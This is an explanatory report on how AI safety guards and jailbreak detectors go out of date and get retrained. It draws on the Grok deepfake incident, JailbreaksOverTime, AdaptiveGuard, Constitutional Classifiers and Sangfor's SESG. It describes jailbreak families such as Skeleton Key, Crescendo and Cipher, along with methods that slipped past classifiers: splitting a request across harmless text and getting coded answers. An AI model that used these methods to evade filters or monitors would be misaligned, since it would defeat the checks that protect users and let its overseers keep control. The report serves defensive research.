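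Most of the images probably fell near that line. Children appeared in less than 1% of the images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate classed as sexualized, and AI Forensics counted people in minimal attire rather than nudity. Nobody has published how many of the images xAI's existing rules covered.

It is also hard to decide which edits to block. A bikini edit is harmless if the person in the photograph asked for it, but Grok cannot verify that. The Canadian regulator accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a service like this. A developer therefore has to either block such edits for everyone, including people editing pictures of themselves, or allow a great deal of abuse. Blocking them seems clearly better, despite some false positives, because these pictures can humiliate people in front of millions.

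### Decisions made before the launch

xAI had seen some of this coming. In a privacy assessment of Grok, it noted that someone could use the model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It nevertheless rated the occasional generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its existing safeguards. One of those was a limit on how many requests people could make without logging in, so that xAI could trace misuse to an account and ban it. That might stop a few determined abusers, but according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI never considered that a large number of users might do it at once.

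xAI also did not assess the @Grok account separately. It reasoned that the account was only another way to reach existing features and involved no new data processing. That was true, but the account also posted its results publicly, which made the harm much greater. A privacy assessment that covers only how data is processed can easily miss this kind of change.

X Corp. similarly overlooked Grok's risks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports under that law had mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of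 2025. If so, even the engineering delay was partly due to a staffing decision, since a team that small could hardly have built and tested new safeguards quickly for three versions of a product.

### Regulators had to decide too

Governments quickly put pressure on the companies. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia did so on January 11. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026). xAI extended its own block on January 14. The timing suggests that the pressure helped, although the companies may already have been planning the change.

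Regulators took much longer to reach formal conclusions. The Canadian regulator, which has no power to issue orders, took almost five months. According to its summary, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), the companies committed to quarterly reports and independent audits of their safeguards. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a separate investigation on January 26, and Vergnolle still described its outcome as pending in early December.

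Ofcom had not reached even a provisional finding by its October update, nine months after it started investigating. While gathering evidence, it noticed an unrelated fault that let some accounts see pornography on X without proving their age. X's operator made "immediate changes" when Ofcom told it about the fault, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X could evidently act fast on a specific fault that a regulator pointed out, at least when fixing it didn't mean giving up a popular feature.

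The law was also behind. Digital Watch noted in *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* that Ofcom could investigate what appeared on X, but not the production of illegal images by the separate Grok service, because the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of generation. This left out the versions of Grok where AI Forensics had found the most explicit material. The EU passed a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in early December 2026, 11 months after the flood of images. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the ban and would rather see regulators enforce the rules that already applied to X when the abuse began.

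## How quickly does an unchanged filter go out of date, and how is that noticed?

Anyone reading X in early January 2026 could see that Grok's filters were failing, but most chatbot conversations are private, so a filter can miss more and more misuse without anyone noticing. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this decline most directly in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using jailbreaks from 2023. They trained a detector on one month of data and tested it on the following nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

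That is a fairly slow decline, but people had written these jailbreaks by hand and shared them online, and new ones tended to resemble old ones. Even a regularly retrained version of the detector caught only about one in ten jailbreaks from two machine-generated kinds that were absent from the data.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. Real traffic from a chatbot company would have been ideal, but privacy restrictions ruled it out. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from an existing collection drawn from sites such as Reddit and Discord. The researchers relabeled that collection because many of its labels were wrong.

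The researchers simulated the other 3,000. JailbreakChat was a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked. From archived copies of the site, the researchers recovered 76 distinct jailbreaks and a record of their votes. For each day they drew ten at random, assuming that half of users favor the jailbreaks with the most votes and half favor those gaining votes fastest. They attached a different harmful request to each. The dates are therefore estimates of when people would have used a jailbreak. Each jailbreak enters the simulation only on the day its votes peaked, which is probably well after someone first used it.

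Reusing 76 jailbreaks also makes the test easier, since a detector that has learned one in June will recognize it in July. The dataset leaves out jailbreaks that take several messages or are written for one specific request, and the study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. For these reasons, real filters may well go out of date faster than this one did.

The choice of filter mattered more than its age in this study. With the threshold set to block 1% of harmless requests, the unchanged detector missed 2.0% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Prompt Guard, a ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13.1%. The comparison favors the researchers' own detector because it was trained on the first month of the same data.

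### How a detector can train itself

The obvious remedy is to have people label new requests every week and retrain on them, but this is expensive. Piet and colleagues tried self-training instead, in which the detector supplies its own labels:

1. People label the first month of requests, and the researchers train a detector on them.
2. The detector classifies each request that arrives during the following week.
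3. The researchers add those requests to the training data, treating the detector's verdicts as correct.
4. They train a new detector on everything collected so far and use it for the next week.

This works when jailbreaks change gradually, because the current detector still recognizes most slightly altered jailbreaks. Training the next detector on those prepares it for further changes.

The self-trained detector, which used human labels from only the first month, caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and blocked 0.1% of harmless requests. Retraining every week on human labels gave the same result, while the unchanged detector caught 95.8%. In the last month of data, the versions retrained weekly and monthly both caught 99.7%.

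How often the detector was retrained mattered much more when people had labeled only the first week. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught while blocking 0.3% of harmless requests. The unchanged detector caught 95.5%.

| Labels used for retraining | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's own | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| Human | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

After a poor start, self-training every month or two worked about as well as leaving the filter unchanged. At a looser threshold, which blocked 1% of harmless requests, it looked slightly worse, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

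Self-training can reinforce a detector's blind spots. If the detector misses a new jailbreak, the jailbreak enters the training data labeled as harmless. The next detector then learns to let it through, probably with more confidence than before. Human labels break this loop because a person can recognize a jailbreak that the detector missed. Under self-training, about nine in ten of the machine-generated jailbreaks would have entered the training data labeled as harmless. An attacker who knew about the system could presumably exploit this by sending many copies of a jailbreak that already works.

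### Testing what a prompt does

For attacks like these, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that tests a prompt's effect and ignores how it looks. The monitor first checks whether the chatbot's answer was harmful, which rules out most traffic with little computation. If the answer was harmful, another model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it was used with. The monitor then adds the jailbreak to each of ten other forbidden requests, which cover different types of harm, and sends them to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor classifies the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

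On the two machine-generated kinds of prompt, the monitor caught 51% and 79% of those that had produced harmful answers, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. On the main dataset, the monitor caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would get 10,000 false alarms, which is too many for automatic retraining. The researchers suggest using the monitor to flag possible new threats for human analysts.

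The monitor needs a harmful answer to work from, so it can't prevent the first successful use. It is also limited by the model that checks the answers, which in this experiment was OpenAI's free moderation service. The service's listed categories include violence, self-harm and hate, but not misinformation, so the monitor's first check would probably miss even a large number of requests for false medical claims.

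### Detecting unfamiliar requests

A guard can also look for requests unlike anything in its training data, known as out-of-distribution inputs. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built such a guard while working with Transurban, a toll road company that had developed an AI customer service assistant. They first tested Llama Guard, Meta's free guard model, which blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same requests when disguised with three different jailbreaks.

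AdaptiveGuard is a small language model of 137 million parameters. As it reads a request, it produces a set of internal numbers for each piece of text. Averaging these gives a single point, *f*, in a space with many dimensions. From the training data, the system has already calculated the central point of the safe requests and that of the unsafe ones. It then measures how far the new request lies from each center, *μ*:

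distance = √[(*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)]

This is the Mahalanobis distance. The matrix Σ records how much the training requests normally vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where they vary little. The system scores each request by the smaller of the two distances. The best-performing version flags a request if its score is higher than those of 99% of the training requests.

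A flagged request triggers an update. The system uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. This takes little compute and helps the guard retain what it learned in earlier training.

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on ten jailbreak techniques and on ordinary harmful and harmless requests. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. About half of the test requests were jailbreaks, and the published rates imply that the detector also flagged roughly 3.5% of the ordinary requests. At those rates, if only one request in a thousand used a new jailbreak, fewer than 3% of the detector's flags would be correct.

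To test updating, the researchers used only the jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. They fed these to the guard one at a time, updated it after each, and measured how many other jailbreaks of the same type it then caught. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to reach its best result, with a range of 2 to 38 across the ten techniques. Llama Guard, updated the same way, needed a median of four. Jailbreaks that encoded the request or translated it into a less common language tended to take longest.

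Each AdaptiveGuard step took 0.6 seconds, so computing time is hardly an obstacle. But each step processes one example, and the operator has to wait for suitable examples to arrive and then separate them from false alarms. A system that treated every flagged request as a jailbreak would soon learn to block harmless users who write in unusual ways.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a pattern across several prompts. The detector in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares a stream of attacks with each known jailbreak method. It averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm only if no known method explains them for three steps in a row. After an attacker switches methods, it takes 12 prompts for the old method's prompts to drop out of the calculation. The detector found 45.8% of unfamiliar methods, and a version that uses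 the whole history of the stream found 64.8%. Both versions take only attack prompts as input, so something else must first separate the attacks from ordinary traffic.

### New harms in ordinary words

A detector of unfamiliar requests may never react to a new harm, because a harmful request can look familiar. A request for a fake review of a video game reads almost exactly like a request for help with an honest one. AdaptiveGuard would probably place it near the center of the safe requests, and since the score is the smaller of the two distances, the request would look entirely normal. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also flag a lot of ordinary traffic. This is why AdaptiveGuard missed two of Sangfor's three new harms.

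Comparing topics works better than looking for odd phrasing. Sangfor's clustering system can detect a group of gambling questions if its training data contains little about gambling. But if the data already includes many harmless gambling questions, harmful ones will be close to them and may not stand out. Ming and colleagues report that in practice the company learns of new harms mainly from its customers.

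Sangfor's security team considers automatic detection of new jailbreaks unreliable and collects examples from customer feedback, recent research papers, security forums and its own red teams (testers who attack the system on purpose).

### Who notices first

The sources of warning differ in how early they can reveal a problem and in what they miss. The times below are the earliest a warning could come, and actual warnings may come much later.

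| Source | Earliest warning | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Red teams | Before any misuse | Harms that nobody thought to test |
| Threat intelligence, such as papers and forums | When someone shares a method | Methods that attackers keep secret; harms specific to one product |
| Detectors of unfamiliar requests | The first request | New harms in ordinary words |
| Monitors that test a prompt's effect | The first harmful answer | Jailbreaks made for one request; harms the answer checker doesn't cover |
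| Clustering of traffic | After enough similar requests, 30 at Sangfor | Rare abuse; traffic that nobody stores |
| User and customer reports | When someone sees the harm and complains | Abuse that only the abuser sees |

User reports are slow, but they can reveal new harms that nobody thought to look for. They work best when there is a visible victim, as with Grok's images. They are less useful when someone gets help writing malware, because that user has no reason to report it.

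False positives are easier to notice, because the blocked user usually knows and may object. They can increase without any new attack. Operators usually choose a threshold by testing the filter on a sample of harmless requests, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that the same threshold may block a different share of such requests once harmless traffic changes. For example, a filter tuned on tidy test questions might block far more of the long, messy prompts people actually write.

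### What privacy hides

Several of these methods require someone to read or store conversations. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the AI provider doesn't keep their requests after answering them. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider can't later search those requests for clusters or run an improved filter over last month's traffic to see what the old one missed. The customer may keep its own logs, but then only the customer can investigate. By contrast, Anthropic retains traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, so it can search the past month.

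Records of blocked requests are a poor way to notice that a filter is out of date. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company launched a safety dashboard in June 2026 that shows business customers which of their users had requests blocked. The dashboard may reveal someone who keeps trying to misuse the service, but it wouldn't show a jailbreak that the filter missed.

Rules about where data may travel can also leave customers with weaker filters. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* describe a service that screens prompts and answers for other companies' AI products. In August 2026, Google gave customers in Melbourne and Seoul the option to keep data in their region while the service processed it. Google later clarified that customers who chose this option could use only the filter for sensitive data, not jailbreak detection. Jailbreak detection became available to Melbourne customers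 using the option on September 24, seven weeks after the option was introduced.

Developers of free, downloadable guards see even less, because other companies run the guards on their own computers. The developers learn about a miss only if someone reports it.

### How often do published guards change?

| Guard or service | Published dates |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | First paper December 2023; version 3 July 23, 2024; version 4 April 29, 2025 |
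| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2024 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 2025 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Current dated version September 26, 2024 |
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | Launched February 3, 2025; nine listed changes to jailbreak detection from March 2025 to November 2026 |
| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | Preview March 2024; later changes undated |

*DARWIN* (2026), which supplies the years for ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, describes such guards as static after deployment. Llama Guard 4 came nine months after Llama Guard 3, based on dates from NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) and There's AI For That's *Llama Guard 3*, a directory page. Over the same length of time, Piet and colleagues' unchanged detector went from missing one jailbreak in 500 to missing one in 18. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, an undated documentation page, still lists Llama Guard 4 in its menu.

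Even researchers keep using old versions. For example, Ming and colleagues compared their 2026 system with Llama Guard 3, although Llama Guard 4 had been out for about a year.

An old guard may still work well, but its test scores may make it look more reliable than it is. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, even though the guard was released that year. Its training data may have included some of the public prompts. The new prompts were often disguised as business or research requests and may have been harder, so the drop can't be attributed to the guard's age.

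Customers can't be sure when a provider-hosted filter last changed, because it may change without notice. Published dates therefore give only an upper bound on the interval between updates. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists a single dated version, now more than two years old, but the company says it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously. It warns customers that policies based on the model's scores may need recalibrating, so an improvement to the model can make a customer's own threshold out of date.

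Microsoft said in 2025 that it regularly adds new defenses to Prompt Shields. A volunteer moderator on a Microsoft forum wrote that the company's Azure OpenAI content filter has no public changelog and that Microsoft doesn't always announce updates (Bedhiafi, 2025, *Updates to content filtering*).

Google publishes the fullest record, but some of its nine changes applied only to certain regions or products. A version number also doesn't fully identify the filter. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists two dates for version 4, September 18 and November 12, 2026, and the later update improved jailbreak detection. Version 3 came out on May 25, 2026, but customers who had chosen the "Stable" setting didn't start getting it until September 18, almost four months later.

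## How fast can a guard model be retrained?

Retraining a guard model against a known jailbreak takes a day or less at two companies that have published their times. Anthropic can make a new version of a classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in one to two hours, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Sangfor's whole cycle takes 16 to 24 hours. Both companies are this fast because other AI models write most of the training examples. People still have to decide what the guard should block, and that can take weeks.

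### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

Training a guard usually takes thousands of examples, but a team that has just discovered a jailbreak may have only one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed having a language model write the rest. Their motivation was that attackers had publicly broken several new defenses within hours of release. If every guard is eventually broken, developers should plan to repair them quickly.

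The researchers gave a free model from Meta one observed jailbreak at a time and asked it to summarize the strategy, then write a similar prompt for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts for each kind of jailbreak and used the results to adapt a defense.

Some of the synthetic variants were useless. In one, a request for bomb-making instructions had become a request for help building an emergency warning signal. A guard trained on many such mistakes, all labeled harmful, could learn to block innocent questions.

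To test the idea, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six families of jailbreak. In PAIR, an attacker model keeps rewriting a request until it gets through. ReNeLLM hides the request inside an ordinary task, and many-shot jailbreaking uses very long prompts. In Skeleton Key, the attacker asks the model to relax its rules. Crescendo leads up to the request over several messages, and Cipher encodes it. The researchers also prepared an altered version of each family, such as one with a different encoding, to imitate attackers who adapt once a defense changes.

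They compared five ways of using the examples, on systems built around three chatbots. The guard in these systems was Llama Guard 2.

| Method | How it works | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | A language model writes a text pattern for each jailbreak and variant, and revises it if it also matches harmless requests. The system blocks any prompt that matches a pattern. | Very good on the same attacks, much worse on altered ones |
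| Fine-tuned guard | The guard gets extra training on the jailbreaks, the variants and an equal number of harmless requests. | Best on both |
| Embedding classifier | A simple statistical model sorts prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. | Much worse on altered attacks than on the same ones |
| Retrieved examples | The system finds the five known jailbreaks or variants most similar to a new prompt and shows them to the guard along with it. | Lost less on altered attacks than pattern rules or embeddings |
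| Defensive prompt | A language model writes a short reminder about safety, which the system adds to the user's prompt before the chatbot reads it. | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on the same ones |

After fine-tuning on one example of each kind of jailbreak, the guard model cut the success rate of the same attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of altered attacks by a factor of more than 15. Pattern rules also cut the success rate of the same attacks by a factor of more than 15 after one example. Most methods improved with more examples, up to 25 of each kind, but the fine-tuned guard remained the most effective.

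Much of the guard's improvement came from training on synthetic variants. When it trained only on copies of the one observed jailbreak, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over attacks using the same jailbreak and altered versions of it. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants for each kind of jailbreak, the attack success rate fell to about 1.3%. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest lowered the attack success rate by about 40%.

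All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, though the increase was very small for the fine-tuned guard. The test may slightly understate how often that guard would refuse harmless requests from other sources, because its harmless training examples came from WildChat, the same collection of conversations that the researchers used to count refusals.

The altered attacks are also milder than what a guard would face in practice, because the researchers fixed them in advance and a real attacker can keep changing a prompt until it works. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the guard adapts may be able to exploit that adaptation, and they leave the question to further research.

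Later systems extend this idea in two ways. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system similar to the retrieved-examples method that updates its own collection. It regularly searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds what it finds without human involvement. It picks datasets partly by popularity, which probably favors older attacks. *DARWIN* pairs a guard with an attack generator that keeps developing new jailbreaks, so the guard can train on some of them before anyone uses them. This guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful content across nine benchmarks. That average excludes harmless requests, so it doesn't show how many of them the guard would block.

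### From experiment to product

Six months after *Rapid Response* appeared, Anthropic adopted the method for its model Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic says it aims to reinforce its classifiers against a newly found jailbreak "within days to weeks", depending on how serious it is. At first these classifiers covered only biological weapons.

Anthropic also tried the method on more realistic data than the benchmark's. It took about 16,000 prompts that invited testers had written to attack an earlier classifier and split them by date. It generated variants of the first half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

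This is good evidence, because the later prompts came from people who were still looking for new ways to get past the old classifier. But they had no chance to adapt to the new one. The retrained classifier also blocked more legitimate science, with false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably reverse this by generating more examples of harmless advanced biology.

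Building and testing the classifier took less than three hours, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic's plan allows one to ten days for fixes that only adjust the classifiers, and weeks to months for fixes that need a new kind of defense. For a ten-day fix, building and testing would take about 1% of the time.

Attackers need longer than that to find the most serious kind of jailbreak. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get a model behind an earlier classifier to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they took about 50 hours on average. If retraining takes three hours, the defender has a clear advantage, as long as somebody reports the jailbreak. Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for at most one day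 in every five to ten.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Synthetic variants need an observed attack to start from. Anthropic's classifiers can also learn from a constitution, without anyone having to collect examples of misuse first. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

1. People write lists of forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
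2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category on both lists. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples, partly with known types of jailbreak. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. The team trains one classifier to read requests and another to read answers, and adds ordinary harmless requests from contractors to the training data.
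5. The team sets the thresholds and tests the classifiers, including on disguises that were absent from the training data.

The second classifier updates its score with every token (a word or piece of a word) the main model writes. If the score crosses the threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

To cover a new harm, the team edits the lists and repeats the remaining steps. Sharma and colleagues say they could quickly adapt their classifiers this way whenever they found a weakness, but they don't give a time. They recommend updating the constitution regularly and testing each new version against old types of jailbreak, since a classifier can improve overall while getting much worse at one of them. They also warn that low-quality synthetic attacks may make a classifier worse, so a team should check its data even when it is in a hurry.

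An estimated 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours on their first version without finding a universal jailbreak. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which retraining the classifier would not have fixed. The software kept showing users a little text after the classifier had flagged the answer.

However, this version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. The researchers then built a version that used less computing power and had a much longer list of permitted content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. The human testers never attacked this version, so the best evidence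 of robustness and the best evidence of usability come from different systems.

Anthropic has since replaced this design because further testing exposed weaknesses in it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of attack that got through. One scatters pieces of a harmful request across harmless text. The other gets the model to answer in coded language, which can look innocent to a classifier that reads the answer without the request.

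The researchers solved much of this by giving a single classifier both the request and the answer. Their existing request classifier did this well without special training. The rate of serious jailbreaks fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. The cost of running the classifiers rose by half.

Most of the remaining work aimed to reduce the compute the system uses. In the final design, a very small classifier reads the main model's activations on all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger one. Anthropic ran this system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a guard classifies requests but the results aren't acted on. It flagged 0.05% of requests and used about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. Testers spent around 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. With counts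 this small, its lead over the single classifier could be due to chance.

Cunningham and colleagues don't say how long the redesign took, but their paper came out a year after the first one. A classifier that couldn't read the requests might never have learned to understand coded answers from new examples alone.

### Weeks of rule-writing for Fable 5

The August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology safeguards shows how long it can take to develop the rules themselves. Anthropic had launched the model with a broad biology filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

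Staff then spent several weeks describing harmless uses in detail in the constitution before retraining the classifier. The update came out on August 7, 59 days after the launch, including the time the model was suspended.

This update cut diversions to a less capable model by about 85%. Fable 5 can now help users interpret lab results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and doctors and nurses can use it for more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains of little use for professional drug development.

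The rules took so long because much of biology serves both medicine and weapons. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A language model can write thousands of examples of allowed and prohibited content, but somebody has to write the rules first, and an error in the rules will end up in all the training data. Anthropic says it may add or remove items on Fable 5's list of prohibited cybersecurity uses. Each change could require another round of training.

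Anthropic gives no figure for how many harmful requests the new biology classifier misses, saying only that it still "generally" responds to dangerous content. Outsiders can therefore tell how much the update helped legitimate users, but not whether it also made misuse easier.

### Sangfor's 16 hours

The most detailed public timetable for retraining comes from Sangfor. Ming and colleagues call its update system SESG, short for Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails.

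| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and describe it | About 2 hours |
| AI models generate about 4,000 examples | About 5 hours |
| The system checks and selects the examples | About 3 hours |
| The system trains the guard on eight high-end graphics processors | About 6 hours |
| Total for a normal update | About 16 hours |
| Corrective training, if the guard falls short | About 8 hours more |

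Before SESG, Sangfor's staff labeled examples by hand, trained the guard, looked at its mistakes and started again, usually several times. That took 40 to 90 hours for each threat. SESG takes 16 hours, and people are needed for only about two of them.

Sangfor, which employs several of the researchers, took these measurements on its own product. The hours don't include detection or the review before release. Ming and colleagues say these two steps have replaced engineering as the limit on update speed.

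#### Confirming the threat

To find unfamiliar topics in traffic, SESG turns each conversation *x* into an embedding φ(*x*) and computes a novelty score:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ [1 − cos(φ(*x*), φ(*x*′))]

The sum runs over the *k* = 10 training examples *x*′ closest to the conversation. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, so the score is the average distance to these examples. If the average cosine is 0.9, the score is 0.1.

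SESG keeps a conversation for review if it scores higher than 99% of the training examples, with each example scored against the others. It recalculates this cutoff after every update, so a topic stops counting as new once the guard has trained on it.

If staff confirm a threat, they write a description of it, including where the boundary lies, and attach at least 30 examples. Doing this for a single topic such as gambling is a much smaller job than rewriting the rules for all of biology, which helps explain how staff can do it within two hours.

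#### Generating the examples

For a new form, SESG derives rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to Sangfor's collection of more than 100,000 plainly worded requests, about half of them harmful. For a new harm, it has language models imitate the examples directly. It uses three models from different companies, partly because each refuses some of these tasks.

About half the examples in each batch are harmless. When the threat is a new harm, every harmless example is on the same topic as the harmful ones. Otherwise the guard could score well by blocking every mention of the topic, such as gambling.

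#### Keeping the hard examples

SESG first checks the format and label of each example and sends faulty ones back for repair. The current guard then judges every example eight times, with some randomness in its answers. An example counts as hard if the guard gets it wrong at least once or if the guard's average confidence is 0.8 or lower.

SESG keeps all the hard examples and only some of the easy ones. For whichever class the guard handles worse, harmful or harmless, it adds at most one easy example for every four hard ones. For the other class, it adds at most one for every two. For example, if a guard tends to miss a new threat, and 1,000 harmful and 400 harmless examples are hard for it, SESG keeps those 1,400 and adds at most 250 easy harmful examples and 200 easy harmless ones.

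The easy examples matter because a guard trained only on its predecessor's mistakes tends to overcorrect. In the gambling update, training on hard examples alone gave an F1 score of 90.1, compared with 98.6 for SESG's selection and 97.3 for the full batch of 4,000. In the role-play update, the selection and the full batch scored almost the same. Compared with the full batch, the selection does little for accuracy, but it cuts the new training data by about a third or more.

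That saving recurs with every update, because Sangfor trains a new guard each time on all the data kept from earlier rounds. Starting over takes longer than adjusting the guard already in service, but it lets the company discard a failed update without lasting effects. It also means training will probably take longer than the current six hours as the company adds more threats.

#### Deciding whether the guard is ready

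| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate new examples; hand the threat to staff after a second failure |
| F1 of 95 or more, and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points | Release the guard |
| Anything in between | Corrective training, then test again |

In corrective training, the guard judges examples repeatedly and is rewarded for correct answers. The training penalizes misses more than false positives and gives the most weight to examples the guard still gets wrong. Two of the six published updates needed this stage. In the role-play update, it raised F1 on the new threat from 93.5 to 98.4 and improved the scores on every earlier threat. But F1 on mathematical notation, which the guard had not trained on yet, dropped from 73.2 to 68.7. Training harder on known threats may therefore make a guard slightly worse against the next one.

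### How good are the retrained guards?

Ming and colleagues compared Sangfor's guard with eight static guards and with AdaptiveGuard. The table gives their F1 scores. For the static guards, it shows the highest score among the eight on each threat.

| Threat | Sangfor before | Sangfor after all six updates | Best static guard | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
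| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.1 | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 97.9 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 | 92.5 |

The biggest gain was on false claims about territory, where F1 rose from 21.6 to 99.0 in the update that targeted them. The static guards also did badly there, but mostly because their developers never meant them to enforce Sangfor's rules. The jailbreaks are a fairer comparison, and the gap on them is much smaller. On the classical Chinese jailbreaks, the best static guard came within three points of Sangfor's guard without any update.

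The test sets also favor Sangfor, because Ming and colleagues built them largely from cases that the company's own guard had got wrong, which lowers the "before" scores. As a check, they recreated three published jailbreak methods that SESG had not used for training. On these, the guard's scores rose from between 71 and 82 to between 92 and 97. These three tests contain no harmless requests, so they don't measure whether the guard became too strict. But on six general benchmarks that include harmless material, no score fell by more than a quarter of a point.

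AdaptiveGuard was sometimes faster than SESG but ended with a lower score on all six threats. Its detector missed two of the threats entirely and flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples of the other four. For those four, the researchers gave AdaptiveGuard the complete batches, so its scores on them are probably higher than they would have been with only the examples it flagged.

From April to June 2026, Sangfor's guard faced 15 new threats, and SESG dealt with 14 of them without further help from staff. Under the manual process, the company could handle three or four a month at most. The system currently covers only single requests and single exchanges, which make up most of Sangfor's traffic. The results therefore don't cover attacks that build up over a long conversation.

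The exception was an attack in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training AI models. SESG failed twice and escalated the problem to staff. The models that write its training examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor. Any method based on synthetic examples has this limit, because a model can't produce useful variations of an attack that it can't write. For such attacks, a company needs people who know the language, and an update probably takes about as long as it used to, roughly 40 to 90 hours.

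## How does a guard that reads a written policy work, and how well does it follow a new one?

A guard that reads a written policy can apply a new rule as soon as someone adds it to the policy, whereas Sangfor has to retrain its guard for each new threat. Policy-reading guards follow lists of separate rules fairly well, including rules they weren't trained on. They do much worse when rules have exceptions or depend on each other, and rewording a policy can change their verdicts even when its meaning stays the same.

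### How gpt-oss-safeguard reaches a verdict

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a free download. A developer gives it a policy and something to judge, such as a user's message, a chatbot's answer or a whole conversation. The model writes its reasoning and then a verdict, and the developer decides what to do with that verdict. If the verdict is wrong, the reasoning may show which sentence of the policy caused the mistake.

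The model reads only text and comes in two sizes. According to OpenAI, the larger has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at a time, and it fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller one is faster. Developers can set how much either version reasons before it answers.

The design comes from Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI built for its own products. The company trained the underlying model by giving it policies and content to label, and rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI says this taught the model to work out how a policy leads to a verdict.

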